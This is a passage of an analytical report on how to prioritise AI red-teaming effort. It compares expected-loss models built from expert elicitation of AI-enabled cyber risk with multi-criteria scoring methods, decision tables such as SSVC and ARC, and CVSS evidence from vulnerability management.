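In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group that has got into a large company's systems tries to create and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. Experts then saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest one its AI model could solve.

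The answers came to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide partly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different views. On the fourth task, the three people who answered in one group settled on 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two who answered in the other both settled on 33%. The first group thought many gangs lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them greatly. The second group thought real malware is messier than the puzzles, so a model could solve the puzzles and still be little help with malware.

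Only seven experts answered throughout, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each harder task. The experts' disagreement is probably the most useful result. It would have been easy to miss if they had all rated the threat 4 out of 5, and more puzzles wouldn't resolve it. Murray and colleagues suggest studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with the real task.

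A larger project by an overlapping team followed in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the starting estimate without AI was

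**10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year**

The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of success at nine steps, such as getting in, running code and copying data out. Each chance has a best estimate and a range; for getting in, the estimate is 60% and the range is 25% to 90%. If every chance were at the bottom of its range, the overall chance of success would be 0.1%, and if every chance were at the top, it would be 43%. Either extreme is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because high and low guesses mostly cancel. But if the victims' defences are better than the researchers assumed, several estimates could be too high at once. The width of the final range therefore depends on how the errors are related, which is harder to estimate than the chance of success at each step.

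The researchers could check whether their answer was sensible because it had units, which a product score of 81 does not. Their figures imply that each ten-person group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per person before costs. All ten groups together would collect about $21 million, compared with $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. Both the amount per person and the total seemed plausible.

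For the ransomware model, the team estimated the effect of AI by giving nine cybersecurity experts tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For the other eight models, they used a language model playing five different experts, because each human had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then do it again after a discussion. They also tried the simulated experts on the ransomware model, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of how much AI would increase the total loss were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

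Given the best benchmark scores of autumn 2025, AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine modelled scenarios. It appeared to lower them in the other two, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, which reduced the means. This effect is the reverse of the payments agent's doubling, and it has little to do with how much AI can help criminals.

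The study also produced some evidence on calibration. An expert who disagrees with everyone else should usually be less certain, so the researchers checked whether each expert's ranges were wider when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This doesn't show who was right, because the group's average may itself be wrong, but it suggests that some experts' ranges are weak indicators of how much they know.

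Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think they can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, make a similar point about using several models. Two models might disagree widely about annual damage and still agree on which precaution would help most, and that agreement may matter more than accuracy. This is encouraging for a red team, which mainly needs comparisons. But models may also agree because they share a wrong assumption. Agreement between the papers could have the same cause, since Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, is an author of all three.

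### When to use numbers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort advanced AI systems into risk tiers. *Risk Tiers*, a June 2025 memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues, presents their conclusions. They favour quantitative estimates wherever modelling is possible. Where the error bars would be unacceptably large, they would describe representative scenarios and assign tiers by how far each has come true. If that is also impossible, they would use the system's capabilities.

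Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the area best suited to quantitative estimates. It has established methods and incident reports, and analysts will probably be able to learn from small AI-enabled attacks before large ones occur. They think the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the outcomes vary so much, and that damage to fundamental rights may never fit a quantitative model. They would also add a safety margin to each tier, with wider margins where measurement is worse. At the company, this would put the payments agent in a higher tier, even if the best estimate of its risk were modest, because nobody knows how often it would cause losses.

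The memo doesn't say how wide an error bar has to be before a company should switch to scenarios. A sensible test would be whether the decision changes within the error bar, whatever its width. The payments agent's estimate spanned a hundredfold range, but there was still a 96% chance that the agent was riskier than the chatbot.

The largest AI developers have made little progress towards expected-loss models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and the rest scored between 4% and 29%. Meta and xAI were the only companies to publish concrete scenarios or the steps that could lead to harm. None of the 12 published probabilities or severities for its scenarios, and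 none stated the risk it would accept as a probability times a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't make clear what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

NVIDIA has a formula, likelihood × severity × observability, that closely resembles the risk priority number. Stelling and colleagues found no sign that the company connects it to particular scenarios.

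These scores cover only what the companies promise in public, and some may do more internally. Anthropic has also replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Still, these documents from leading developers contain no expected-loss model that another company could copy.

### Too little data, and attackers who adapt

The most common objection to these models is that nobody has the data. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-enabled fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Even ordinary ransomware, which has existed for decades, is hard to measure, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found estimates of the mean ransom payment ranging from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, and estimates of the share of victims who pay ranging from 30% to at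 least 56%. They used the low figure for both, which gives an average payment of $165,000 per successful attack. The high figures would give about $2.2 million, although they partly reflect larger victims.

A company has better data on systems that cause frequent losses. If the chatbot causes 12 small losses in its first year, the company can estimate their frequency to within about 30%. The payments agent may cause none for a decade. An expected-loss model is therefore less reliable for the agent, which accounts for most of the expected loss, than for the chatbot.

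This also makes the model hard to test. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes AI risk models describe haven't happened, and that the models are meant to prevent them. They suggest checking instead whether the conclusions survive reasonable changes to the inputs. This check can expose a fragile model, but a model can pass it and still leave out the event that matters. Krisper, who argues strongly for quantitative methods, accepts that they are no better than ratings at revealing a missing factor.

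Attackers create a different problem, because they can change the frequency deliberately. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will publish a reliable trick for fooling payments agents. With the trick in circulation, the company would suffer five loss events a year, and without it 0.05. The average is

**0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.30 events a year**

and five-sixths of it comes from the case in which the trick gets out. An analyst who relied on a quiet past would estimate 0.05, a sixth of the right figure. Writing the two cases down separately fixes this particular mistake, but only if someone thinks of the second case.

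Defenders adapt as well. Murray, Quarks and colleagues left new defences out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their estimates of the harm could be too high as a result. Jackson and colleagues discuss models in which attackers and defenders respond to each other, but these need many more inputs. The alternative is to keep the model simple and revise it often, but the workshop's participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. One company with a short list of systems has a better chance. It could revise the frequencies after every round of testing, when it has new results and attackers may be about to move elsewhere.

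### When the mean won't settle down

Some losses have heavy tails, meaning that rare, enormous ones contribute much of the average. Suppose a loss from the payments agent is always at least $1 million, and the chance that it exceeds *x* million dollars is

**1 ÷ xᵃ**

where a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* is 1.2, the chance of losing more than $10 million in one event is 6.3%, and the mean loss is $6 million. If *a* is 1.05, the chance is 8.9% and the mean is $21 million. The company would need hundreds of incidents to tell the two apart, yet one mean is three and a half times the other. If *a* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of a simulation simply keeps growing as the computer adds more years.

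The experts' estimates in the ransomware study had this sort of tail. The mean of their combined distribution was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values, so a few very large values determined it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a certain loss. That chance is much more stable in this example, since 6.3% and 8.9% would probably lead to the same decision.

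A limit on losses also makes the mean more stable. If the company is worth $100 million and can't lose more than that, the two means become $4.0 million and $5.1 million. But customers and creditors, who had no say in the estimate, bear any loss beyond the limit.

### Whose losses, and at what price?

The chatbot's $5,000 per event is what the company pays, perhaps for a refund and some staff time. If each event also costs customers a total of $50,000, the chatbot's expected loss is 12 × $55,000 = $660,000 a year, which is more than the payments agent's $500,000. The company has to decide whose losses to count before it estimates anything. A method designed for an organisation's own cyber risk makes it easy to leave out customers' losses.

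Some harms have no obvious price, such as a chatbot encouraging a distressed person to hurt themselves or a screening tool treating applicants unfairly for years. Governments do put a money value on reducing the risk of death when they plan roads, and lists of catastrophes often place deaths and dollars side by side. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI counts more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, which would be $20 million a life if read as an exchange rate. xAI's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion would make it $10 million. Neither threshold was meant as an exchange rate, which is a good reason not to use it as one.

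The company can avoid part of the problem by estimating separate totals for money lost, people seriously hurt and people whose private data leaked, each with its own exceedance curve. If one system is worst on all three, the company doesn't need to put a money value on injuries or leaks. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how to weigh the three against each other, since those weights can't come from a simulation.

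### Do ordinal scores hide the same guesses?

Defenders of expected-loss models can answer most of these objections. Someone who rates the payments agent's exposure 2 has also guessed how often trouble will reach it, with the same poor data and the same adaptable attackers, but the rating makes the guess harder to see. Given the losses per event in the table, someone who puts the document assistant ahead of the payments agent must believe that the agent will fail less than once in a hundred years. An engineer can dispute that estimate more easily than a score of 81 against 80.

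An expected-loss model need not take much more work, either. Rating 30 systems on four factors takes 120 judgements. Hubbard's simplest form, with two loss events per system, also takes 120, made up of 60 probabilities and 60 cost ranges. More elaborate models take far longer. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether more complexity was worthwhile with such sparse data, and feared that it would give a false sense of accuracy. Participants thought estimates to the nearest power of ten might be a realistic goal. Such estimates amount to ratings on a logarithmic scale with defined levels, which a company can add up on paper.

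The argument that ratings conceal guesses in dollars works well against the product score, because multiplying ratings commits the company to trade-offs that nobody has examined. It works less well against ratings that staff use only to rank systems. An assessor who rates an unfair screening tool "severe" may not have guessed the loss in dollars at all. Demanding a figure creates a new judgement, which managers may mistake for a measurement.

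People can also know which of two risks is larger without knowing how large either is. Suppose an engineer is certain that a coding agent is riskier when it can change live systems than when it can only read them, but has little idea how often either version will cause a loss. The engineer gives a 90% range of 0.01 to 1 loss events a year for the read-only version and 0.02 to 2 for the other. If the simulation draws the two frequencies independently from bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the read-only version comes out riskier in 36% of the draws, contradicting what the engineer knows. A pair of ordinal ratings would have recorded the order correctly. The analyst can fix the model by asking for one frequency and the ratio between the two frequencies, but has to know to ask for the ratio.

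## Can multi-criteria methods or decision tables replace the product?

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria using explicitly elicited scores and weights. Most of these methods start from ratings like the company's, then require users to judge how much each step on each scale matters, which is built into the product score as an assumption. Decision tables assign a priority class to each combination of ratings without arithmetic.

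### Value functions and swing weights

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the best-known of these methods, multi-attribute value theory, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Its usual form is a weighted sum:

**score = w₁v₁(impact) + w₂v₂(exposure) + w₃v₃(autonomy) + w₄v₄(change rate)**

Each *v* is a value function that gives a factor's lowest level 0 points, its highest level 100 and the other levels something in between. The weights add up to 1. For the company, more points mean a greater need for testing.

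*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) describes how to find points for the levels in between by asking people to compare imaginary changes. The company could ask its staff how much more a system would worry them if its impact rose from level 1 to level 5, and how much of that extra worry would come from the rise to level 3. If they say 30%, level 3 gets 30 points. As a check, the rise from level 3 to level 5 should worry them more than twice as much as the rise from level 1 to level 3. Staff who dislike giving numbers can use MACBETH, which lets them describe each difference in words from "very weak" to "extreme". A program then finds points that fit their answers and flags contradictions.

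Suppose the staff settle on these values:

| Level | Impact | Exposure | Autonomy | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Swing weighting* sets the weights by asking about specific changes in each factor, rather than how important each factor is. Morton calls questions about general importance meaningless. Nobody can say whether money matters more than lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. The staff imagine a system at level 1 on every factor and decide that a jump to level 5 would be worst for impact. They then judge that the same jump would be half as bad for exposure, 30% as bad for autonomy and 20% as bad for change rate. Dividing each rating by the total gives weights of 0.5 for impact, 0.25 for exposure, 0.15 for autonomy and 0.1 for change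 rate.

These weights apply only to these scales. If the company redefined impact level 5 as a loss of £100,000 instead of £10 million, the weight on impact should fall, even if nobody had changed their mind about how much impact matters in general.

The payments agent now scores 68, the chatbot 39 and the document assistant 37. If the weight on impact changes and the other three factors share the rest in the same proportions, the payments agent stays first as long as impact has more than 26% of the weight. Below that, the chatbot leads. The document assistant overtakes the chatbot when impact has more than 55%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the payments agent ranks first, but it can have little confidence about which of the other two ranks second.

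The document assistant can't come first outright under any weights. On every factor, the average of the other two systems' points is at least as high as its own, so at least one of them always matches or beats its total. Morton points out that this can happen to an option that no other option dominates.

### When adding is allowed

A weighted sum requires the independence that conjoint measurement tests for, where trade-offs between some factors don't depend on the levels of the others. If that holds, some set of value functions will rank the systems correctly. But Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, warn that people who use the standard questions to estimate those functions may still get them wrong. Asking about one factor at a time works only if *difference independence* also holds, meaning that a step on one factor matters equally whatever the levels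 of the others.

Risk often violates this second condition. Suppose a system's yearly loss is its number of users multiplied by the loss per user. The company's systems have between 1,000 and 100,000 users and lose between £1 and £100 per user. If asked for the halfway point on the user scale, most people would probably say about 50,000. But adding the scores ranks the systems correctly only if the halfway point is 10,000, because going from 1,000 to 10,000 users and from 10,000 to 100,000 both multiply the loss by ten.

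The mistake can reverse a ranking. A system with 100,000 users that loses £1 per user costs £100,000 a year, and one with 20,000 users that loses £20 per user costs £400,000. With equal weights and evenly spaced points, the first system scores 50 and the second 19. Logarithmic points leave the first at 50 but raise the second to 65.

Smith and Dyer find the same error in a model of health. When quality of life ranges from 0.2 to 1, the natural midpoint is 0.6, but the correct one for their additive model is 0.447. A careful interviewer would find the correct midpoint by asking people how much of another factor they would give up for each step, but Smith and Dyer say almost nobody does this because the questions are very hard to answer. A simpler precaution for risk scales is to define each level as a multiple of the one below, such as ten times as many users, before anyone assigns points.

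Some economists distrust questions about strength of preference. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who would answer such a question "by asking what it meant". The company could make the question more concrete by asking how much it would pay each year to move a system from one level to another. This would make the answers easier to interpret, but adding up the payments still relies on the same independence conditions.

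### Keeney and Raiffa's way of multiplying

Keeney and Raiffa also have a multiplicative form, for cases where the factors reinforce one another or substitute for one another:

**1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)(1 + Kk₃u₃)(1 + Kk₄u₄)**

Here each *uᵢ* is a factor's value on a scale from 0 to 1, and *u* is the overall score on the same scale. Each *kᵢ* is the score of a system at the top level on that factor and the bottom level on all the others. The constant *K* makes a system at the top level on everything score exactly 1, so it must satisfy

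**1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂)(1 + Kk₃)(1 + Kk₄)**

If the four *k*s add up to 1, the formula reduces to the weighted sum. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions under which one of these two forms must be right. They involve only trade-offs between two factors at a time or gambles on a single factor, so a decision-maker has a reasonable chance of checking them. (Gambles come in because the original theory concerns utility, which also reflects people's attitudes to uncertainty. The company can use the same formula for values under a similar independence condition.)

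*Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) explains that, once the conditions hold, one more question is enough to choose between the two forms. The company could ask how worrying a system would be if it had top impact and the bottom level on everything else, compared with one at the top on everything. The weighted sum implies an answer of 50%. The scores below, out of 100, are for that answer and two others, with the same value functions and the same proportions between the swings.

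| Top impact alone, as a share of the maximum | K | A, chatbot | B, payments agent | C, document assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.83 | 21 | 42 | 22 |
| 50% | 0 | 39 | 68 | 37 |
| 80% | −0.86 | 54 | 88 | 50 |

At 20%, harm is large only when several factors are high, so the document assistant, whose factor levels are more even, scores slightly above the chatbot. At 80%, one severe factor is nearly enough to cause large harm, much as in OWASP's AIVSS formula. The payments agent ranks first in every row. A factor at its lowest level makes its bracket equal to 1, so it never cancels the other factors.

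The ordinary product score is a member of this family. A rating from 1 to 5 can be written as 1 + 4*u*, where *u* runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps. Multiplying four of these gives Keeney and Raiffa's formula with *K* = 624 and every *k* equal to 4/624, or 0.64%. Anyone who multiplies the raw ratings therefore assumes, without checking whether the company agrees, that a system with catastrophic impact and the lowest rating on everything else deserves less than 1% of the maximum concern.

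The full method takes 16 judgements: 12 intermediate points, three comparisons of swings and the extra question. The company makes them once for the whole portfolio, so they take little work compared with rating 30 systems on four factors.

### Weighted products and paired comparisons

The weighted product model raises each rating to a power equal to its weight and multiplies the results. It suits quantities on ratio scales, but with ratings it only replaces the hidden equal weights with chosen ones and keeps the arbitrary codes. With the swing weights above and codes from 1 to 5, the payments agent scores 3.5, the document assistant 3.0 and the chatbot 2.7. If the company recodes exposure alone as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the chatbot moves from last place to first with 3.6, while the payments agent scores 3.5. Nothing in the model justifies using swing weights as powers either, since the staff's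 answers were about sums.

Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s. In it, people compare two systems at a time and say how many times more of a factor one has than the other, usually on a scale up to 9. The method turns their answers into shares that add up to 100% on each factor, then scores each system by the weighted average of its shares. Comparing two things is easier than rating one in isolation, and the method can measure how much a person's answers contradict one another.

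Its best-known fault is *rank reversal*, in which adding an option changes the order of the others. Suppose the company compares only the chatbot and the payments agent on impact and exposure, weighted equally. The staff say the agent has four times the chatbot's impact and the chatbot has five times the agent's exposure. Later the company launches a second chatbot identical to the first.

| | Impact share | Exposure share | Average |
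|---|---|---|---|
| *Before* | | | |
| Chatbot | 20% | 83% | 52% |
| Payments agent | 80% | 17% | 48% |
| *After* | | | |
| Chatbot | 17% | 45% | 31% |
| Payments agent | 67% | 9% | 38% |
| Second chatbot | 17% | 45% | 31% |

The payments agent overtakes the original chatbot, although nobody has changed their assessment of either. The two chatbots split the exposure points, while the agent keeps most of the impact points. Ranking the original chatbot lower is wrong for a red team, since one finding might lead to fixes in both chatbots.

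Dividing by the highest system's figure instead of the total prevents this reversal. But if the company launched a system with twice the chatbot's exposure, the chatbot's exposure score would halve and the agent could overtake it again. The value functions above avoid the problem because they fix 0 and 100 to described levels, whichever systems are in the portfolio. Morton notes that decision analysts have criticised AHP for these reversals, whereas MACBETH is fully compatible with value theory.

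### Outranking

Outranking methods treat the factors rather like voters. Bernard Roy and colleagues at the French consultancy SEMA developed one such method, ELECTRE, in the 1960s after having trouble with weighted sums. In its simplest form, system A outranks system B if the factors on which A scores at least as high as B carry enough of the total weight, and B is not so far ahead on any factor that it triggers a veto.

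Suppose an outranking method uses the swing weights as voting weights. One system outranks another if it gets at least 60% of the vote, unless the other system vetoes this by leading by three levels on a factor. The payments agent outranks the document assistant because it is higher on impact and autonomy, which together have 65% of the weight. The assistant outranks the chatbot because it is higher on the same two factors. The payments agent also gets 65% of the vote against the chatbot, but the chatbot leads by three levels on exposure, so the veto applies and neither outranks the other.

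Knowing that the chatbot and the agent are hard to compare is useful, and the veto prevents lower ratings on other criteria from offsetting a severe one. But the company still has to choose which of the two to test first, and the result depends on the thresholds it sets. If it required 70% of the vote, no system would outrank any other.

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, can produce a complete ranking. For each pair of systems, it converts the difference on each factor into a preference between 0 and 1, then adds up the weighted preferences. A system's score is the average preference for it over the others minus the average preference for the others over it. With the simplest rule, in which any lead counts as a full preference, the payments agent scores 0.30, the document assistant 0 and the chatbot −0.30.

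This method also suffers from rank reversal. Suppose the company registers three simple public web tools, each rated 1, 4, 1 and 4. The chatbot rates higher than them on three factors and ties on the fourth, while the other two systems rate lower than them on exposure and change rate. The chatbot's score rises to 0.42, the payments agent's stays at 0.30 and the document assistant's rises to 0.18, so registering three almost harmless tools moves the chatbot from last place to first.

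### Rules that need only the order

Some methods use only the order of the levels. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, propose one for failure analysis. If all the factors are equally important, a failure's score is its lowest rating. They also describe a variant that takes the highest rating. Among the company's systems, the first rule scores the document assistant 3 and the other two 2 each, so the assistant ranks first. The variant scores the assistant 3 and the other two 5 each, so the assistant ranks last.

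Both rules give the same ranking after any recoding that keeps the four scales aligned, but Franceschini and Galetto have to assume that the same level means the same danger on every scale. The first rule also obscures a severe rating more than the product does, because a single low rating determines the whole score. A rule that uses only the order of the levels isn't necessarily sensible, and somebody still has to decide which combinations of ratings matter.

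A decision table records that decision for every combination. The car industry adopted one in 2019, when the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook on failure analysis (AIAG and VDA, 2019). The handbook replaced the risk priority number with Action Priority, a table that rates each of the 1,000 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection as high, medium or low priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. AIAG and VDA note in their slides that all combinations whose ratings multiply to 80 got the same risk priority number.

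According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, a team must find a way to reduce the risk or improve its controls if the priority class is high, and should do so if it is medium. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another failure analysis standard, has since introduced the same method.

Recoding the levels can't change a class, because the table looks up levels without calculating with them. A table can also let a very high occurrence outweigh one level of severity, which Wheeler's strict order of factors can't do. But a table for the company's four five-level factors would need 625 entries. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, consider it unrealistic to ask an expert for the hundreds of judgements that a complete set of if–then rules may need.

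### Decision trees for software flaws

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) requires fewer judgements because it has fewer questions, with fewer possible answers. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, designed it as an alternative to CVSS scores for known software flaws. They write that "Decisions are not numbers" and avoid numbers in both inputs and results. Numbers help when people have data and agree on how to measure, but in their view the management of software flaws doesn't yet meet either condition. AI red teaming doesn't seem to meet them either.

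The US cybersecurity agency uses a version with four questions (CISA, 2022). An analyst records whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the affected systems matter to essential work and public well-being. The last answer combines two three-level ratings into one, which cuts the table from 108 rows to 36. Of these, 18 lead to Track (fix on the normal schedule), 4 to Track* (the same, but watch more closely), 10 to Attend (fix sooner than normal) and 4 to Act (fix as soon as possible).

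Low ratings on some factors can still lower the priority of a flaw with a severe rating on another. Suppose a flaw would give attackers total control of a highly important system, but they could not automate the attack. The decision is Act if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Attend if only a public demonstration exists, and Track* if there is neither. Unlike a product, the table lets anyone who disagrees with the Track* decision point to its row and argue for changing it.

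Spring and colleagues call their trees hypotheses that need testing. A red team could not use them unchanged, because the first question is about attacks on a known flaw, whereas testers are looking for unknown ones. CISA's version also has no "unknown" answer, so analysts must choose the most reasonable assumption. For an untested AI system, "unknown" is often the correct answer and a good reason to test.

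The company could write its own much smaller table, such as one that uses impact and the higher of the exposure and autonomy levels.

| | Exposure and autonomy both 1–2 | Higher of the two is 3 | Higher of the two is 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact 4–5** | Soon | Soon | Now |
| **Impact 3** | Later | Soon | Soon |
| **Impact 1–2** | Later | Later | Soon |

The table omits change rate because a relevant change can trigger another look at the system. The payments agent goes into Now, and the chatbot and the document assistant go into Soon. The software-deployment agent described earlier, with ratings of 5, 1, 5 and 3, also goes into Now, although its product of 75 put it behind all three. The nine entries are judgements that other people might dispute, but a manager can read the whole policy in a minute. Grouping levels 4 and 5 on two scales also assumes that the two levels mark similar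 concern on each scale.

The lowest class needs a deadline, or systems could stay in it indefinitely. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines deferring a flaw as "do not act at present", and says many organisations are expected to resolve deferred flaws in due time, perhaps within 90 days.

### When one high rating is enough

The simplest way to keep other factors from offsetting a severe one is to let the severe factor set the risk tier alone. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. An agent is High risk if any rating is 3 or if it is at the highest of five levels on a separate autonomy scale. Of the remaining agents, those rated 1 on every applicable dimension are Low risk and the rest are Medium. The framework also calculates an average, but under its published rules the average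 never changes the tier.

The cost is a very crowded top tier. Twelve ratings from 1 to 3 can combine in 3¹² = 531,441 ways, and only 2¹² = 4,096 of these contain no 3. The share that lands in the top tier is

**1 − 4,096 ÷ 531,441 = 99.2%**

even before counting agents that get there through the separate autonomy level. Just one combination is Low.

Real ratings are not spread evenly over the combinations. In ARC's illustrative profiles of seven types of agent, 11 of the 84 ratings (13%) are 3s. Four of the seven types (57%) are High and the other three are Medium. If the 3s fell independently at that rate, about 81% of agents would be High, but the actual share is lower because the 3s cluster in a few types.

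One of those Medium ratings is doubtful. On ARC's scale, an agent that can execute transactions in full gets a 3 for action authority, but ARC's sample transaction agent, a type that carries out purchases and payments, gets a 1. A 3 would move it to High and make the count five out of seven. A rule based on the highest rating is very sensitive to a single missed 3, although a 3 given by mistake errs on the side of caution.

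ARC's paper acknowledges that the rule may be too restrictive and could discourage useful tools, but argues that no number of low ratings should offset a high one. This is a reasonable policy for deciding which agents need strict controls, since several agents can have them at once. It is less useful for deciding which to test first. The company's chatbot would be rated High because it faces the public, and the payments agent because it can move money. If the document assistant read regulated personal data, it would be rated High too, and the rule would not rank the three.

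### What each method repairs

No method in this group fixes every fault of the product score, and the methods that give the most information about the size of a difference also require the most from staff.

| Method | Do its numbers have a meaning? | Can low ratings cancel a severe one? | How easily can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of values | Yes, if the independence conditions hold | They dilute it | Well, if the company publishes the points and weights |
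| Keeney–Raiffa multiplicative form | Yes, under weaker conditions | As much as the company chooses | Poorly; few managers could explain *K* |
| Weighted product | Only with ratio-scale inputs | Yes | The formula is clear, but the effect of the codes is not |
| AHP | Doubtful, since scores depend on which systems are present | They dilute it | The comparisons are clear, but the reversals are surprising |
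| Outranking | As votes, not amounts of risk | A veto can prevent it | Moderately; the thresholds need defending |
| Decision table or tree | It needs none | Only where the table allows it | Very well |
| ARC's highest-rating rule | The tier uses only the order of the levels | No | Very well |

For a company that only needs to sort its systems into classes, a short decision table looks like the best replacement. It relies on judgements that people can make, and its errors are easy to find. A weighted sum of values is more useful within a class, where the company needs to rank its systems and has time to check that the weights make sense. All of these methods depend on the original ratings, so careful weights won't help if the owner of the payments agent has understated its impact.

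### From a class to a number of days

A priority class doesn't determine how many hours of testing to do. A "Now" rating for the payments agent, for example, doesn't settle whether it needs three days of testing or thirty. Spring and colleagues also deliberately leave the order within a class open, so an organisation can fix three flaws with the same priority in whatever order is convenient.

Morton describes how to allocate a budget with multi-criteria scores. The company would divide each option's benefit by its cost, then fund options from the highest ratio down until the money ran out. This usually gives a good result when there are many options. But each option has to be a piece of testing, and its benefit has to be the improvement over doing nothing. The value of a system's second week of testing depends on what the first week achieved, so the company would have to score the second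 week by what it adds to the first.

Suppose it has 15 tester-days to spend in blocks of five, and the staff judge the benefit of each block in points.

| System | First five days | Next five days |
|---|---|---|
| B, payments agent | 30 | 12 |
| A, chatbot | 20 | 15 |
| C, document assistant | 14 | 6 |

Each block takes five days, so the company picks the three with the most points. The payments agent gets five days and the chatbot gets ten, although the agent is in the higher class. The staff could not have derived the 12 and the 15 from the four ratings, because the ratings leave out detection rates and how much the developers can fix.

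## Is there evidence that scores direct effort better than judgement or chance?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would have some red teams choose AI systems by score and others by judgement or at random, then compare the flaws they found or the harm they prevented. Much of the case for and against scores so far rests on arithmetic and hypothetical portfolios.

Papers on AI red teaming rarely describe how teams choose their targets. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers, none of which covered the pre-engagement stage, when a team normally decides what to test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope of an exercise or how to assess one. A "finding" could be a rude reply in one exercise and a leaked database in another, so pooling existing results wouldn't help much.

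The closest tests come from vulnerability management, the work of deciding which known software flaws to fix first. Like AI red teams, companies doing this work are short of time. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Researchers can later find out which flaws attackers used and check whether a score pointed to the right ones.

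### Fixing flaws by severity score

CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score that OWASP's formula starts from, is related to the product score. The version in use in the early 2010s multiplied three coded ratings to calculate how easy a flaw was to exploit, then combined the result with a measure of impact. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) tested this version on 49,599 published flaws. Records from the security company Symantec listed 1,277 flaws that attackers had used.

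The score does better than chance on a simple count. Flaws scoring 9 or more made up 14% of published flaws but 48% of the flaws attackers used. A company that fixed only the flaws scoring 9 or more would have fixed more than three times as many attacked flaws as a company that fixed the same number at random.

That comparison could be misleading, because the attacked flaws may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the software they affect. Allodi and Massacci therefore ran a case-control study, the method doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer by comparing lung cancer patients with similar people who didn't have the disease. They treated exploitation like the disease and a CVSS score of 6 or more like smoking. They drew 400 random samples of published flaws with the same kinds of impact as the attacked ones. In a typical sample, attackers had used 5% of the flaws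 that scored 6 or more and 1.4% of the others.

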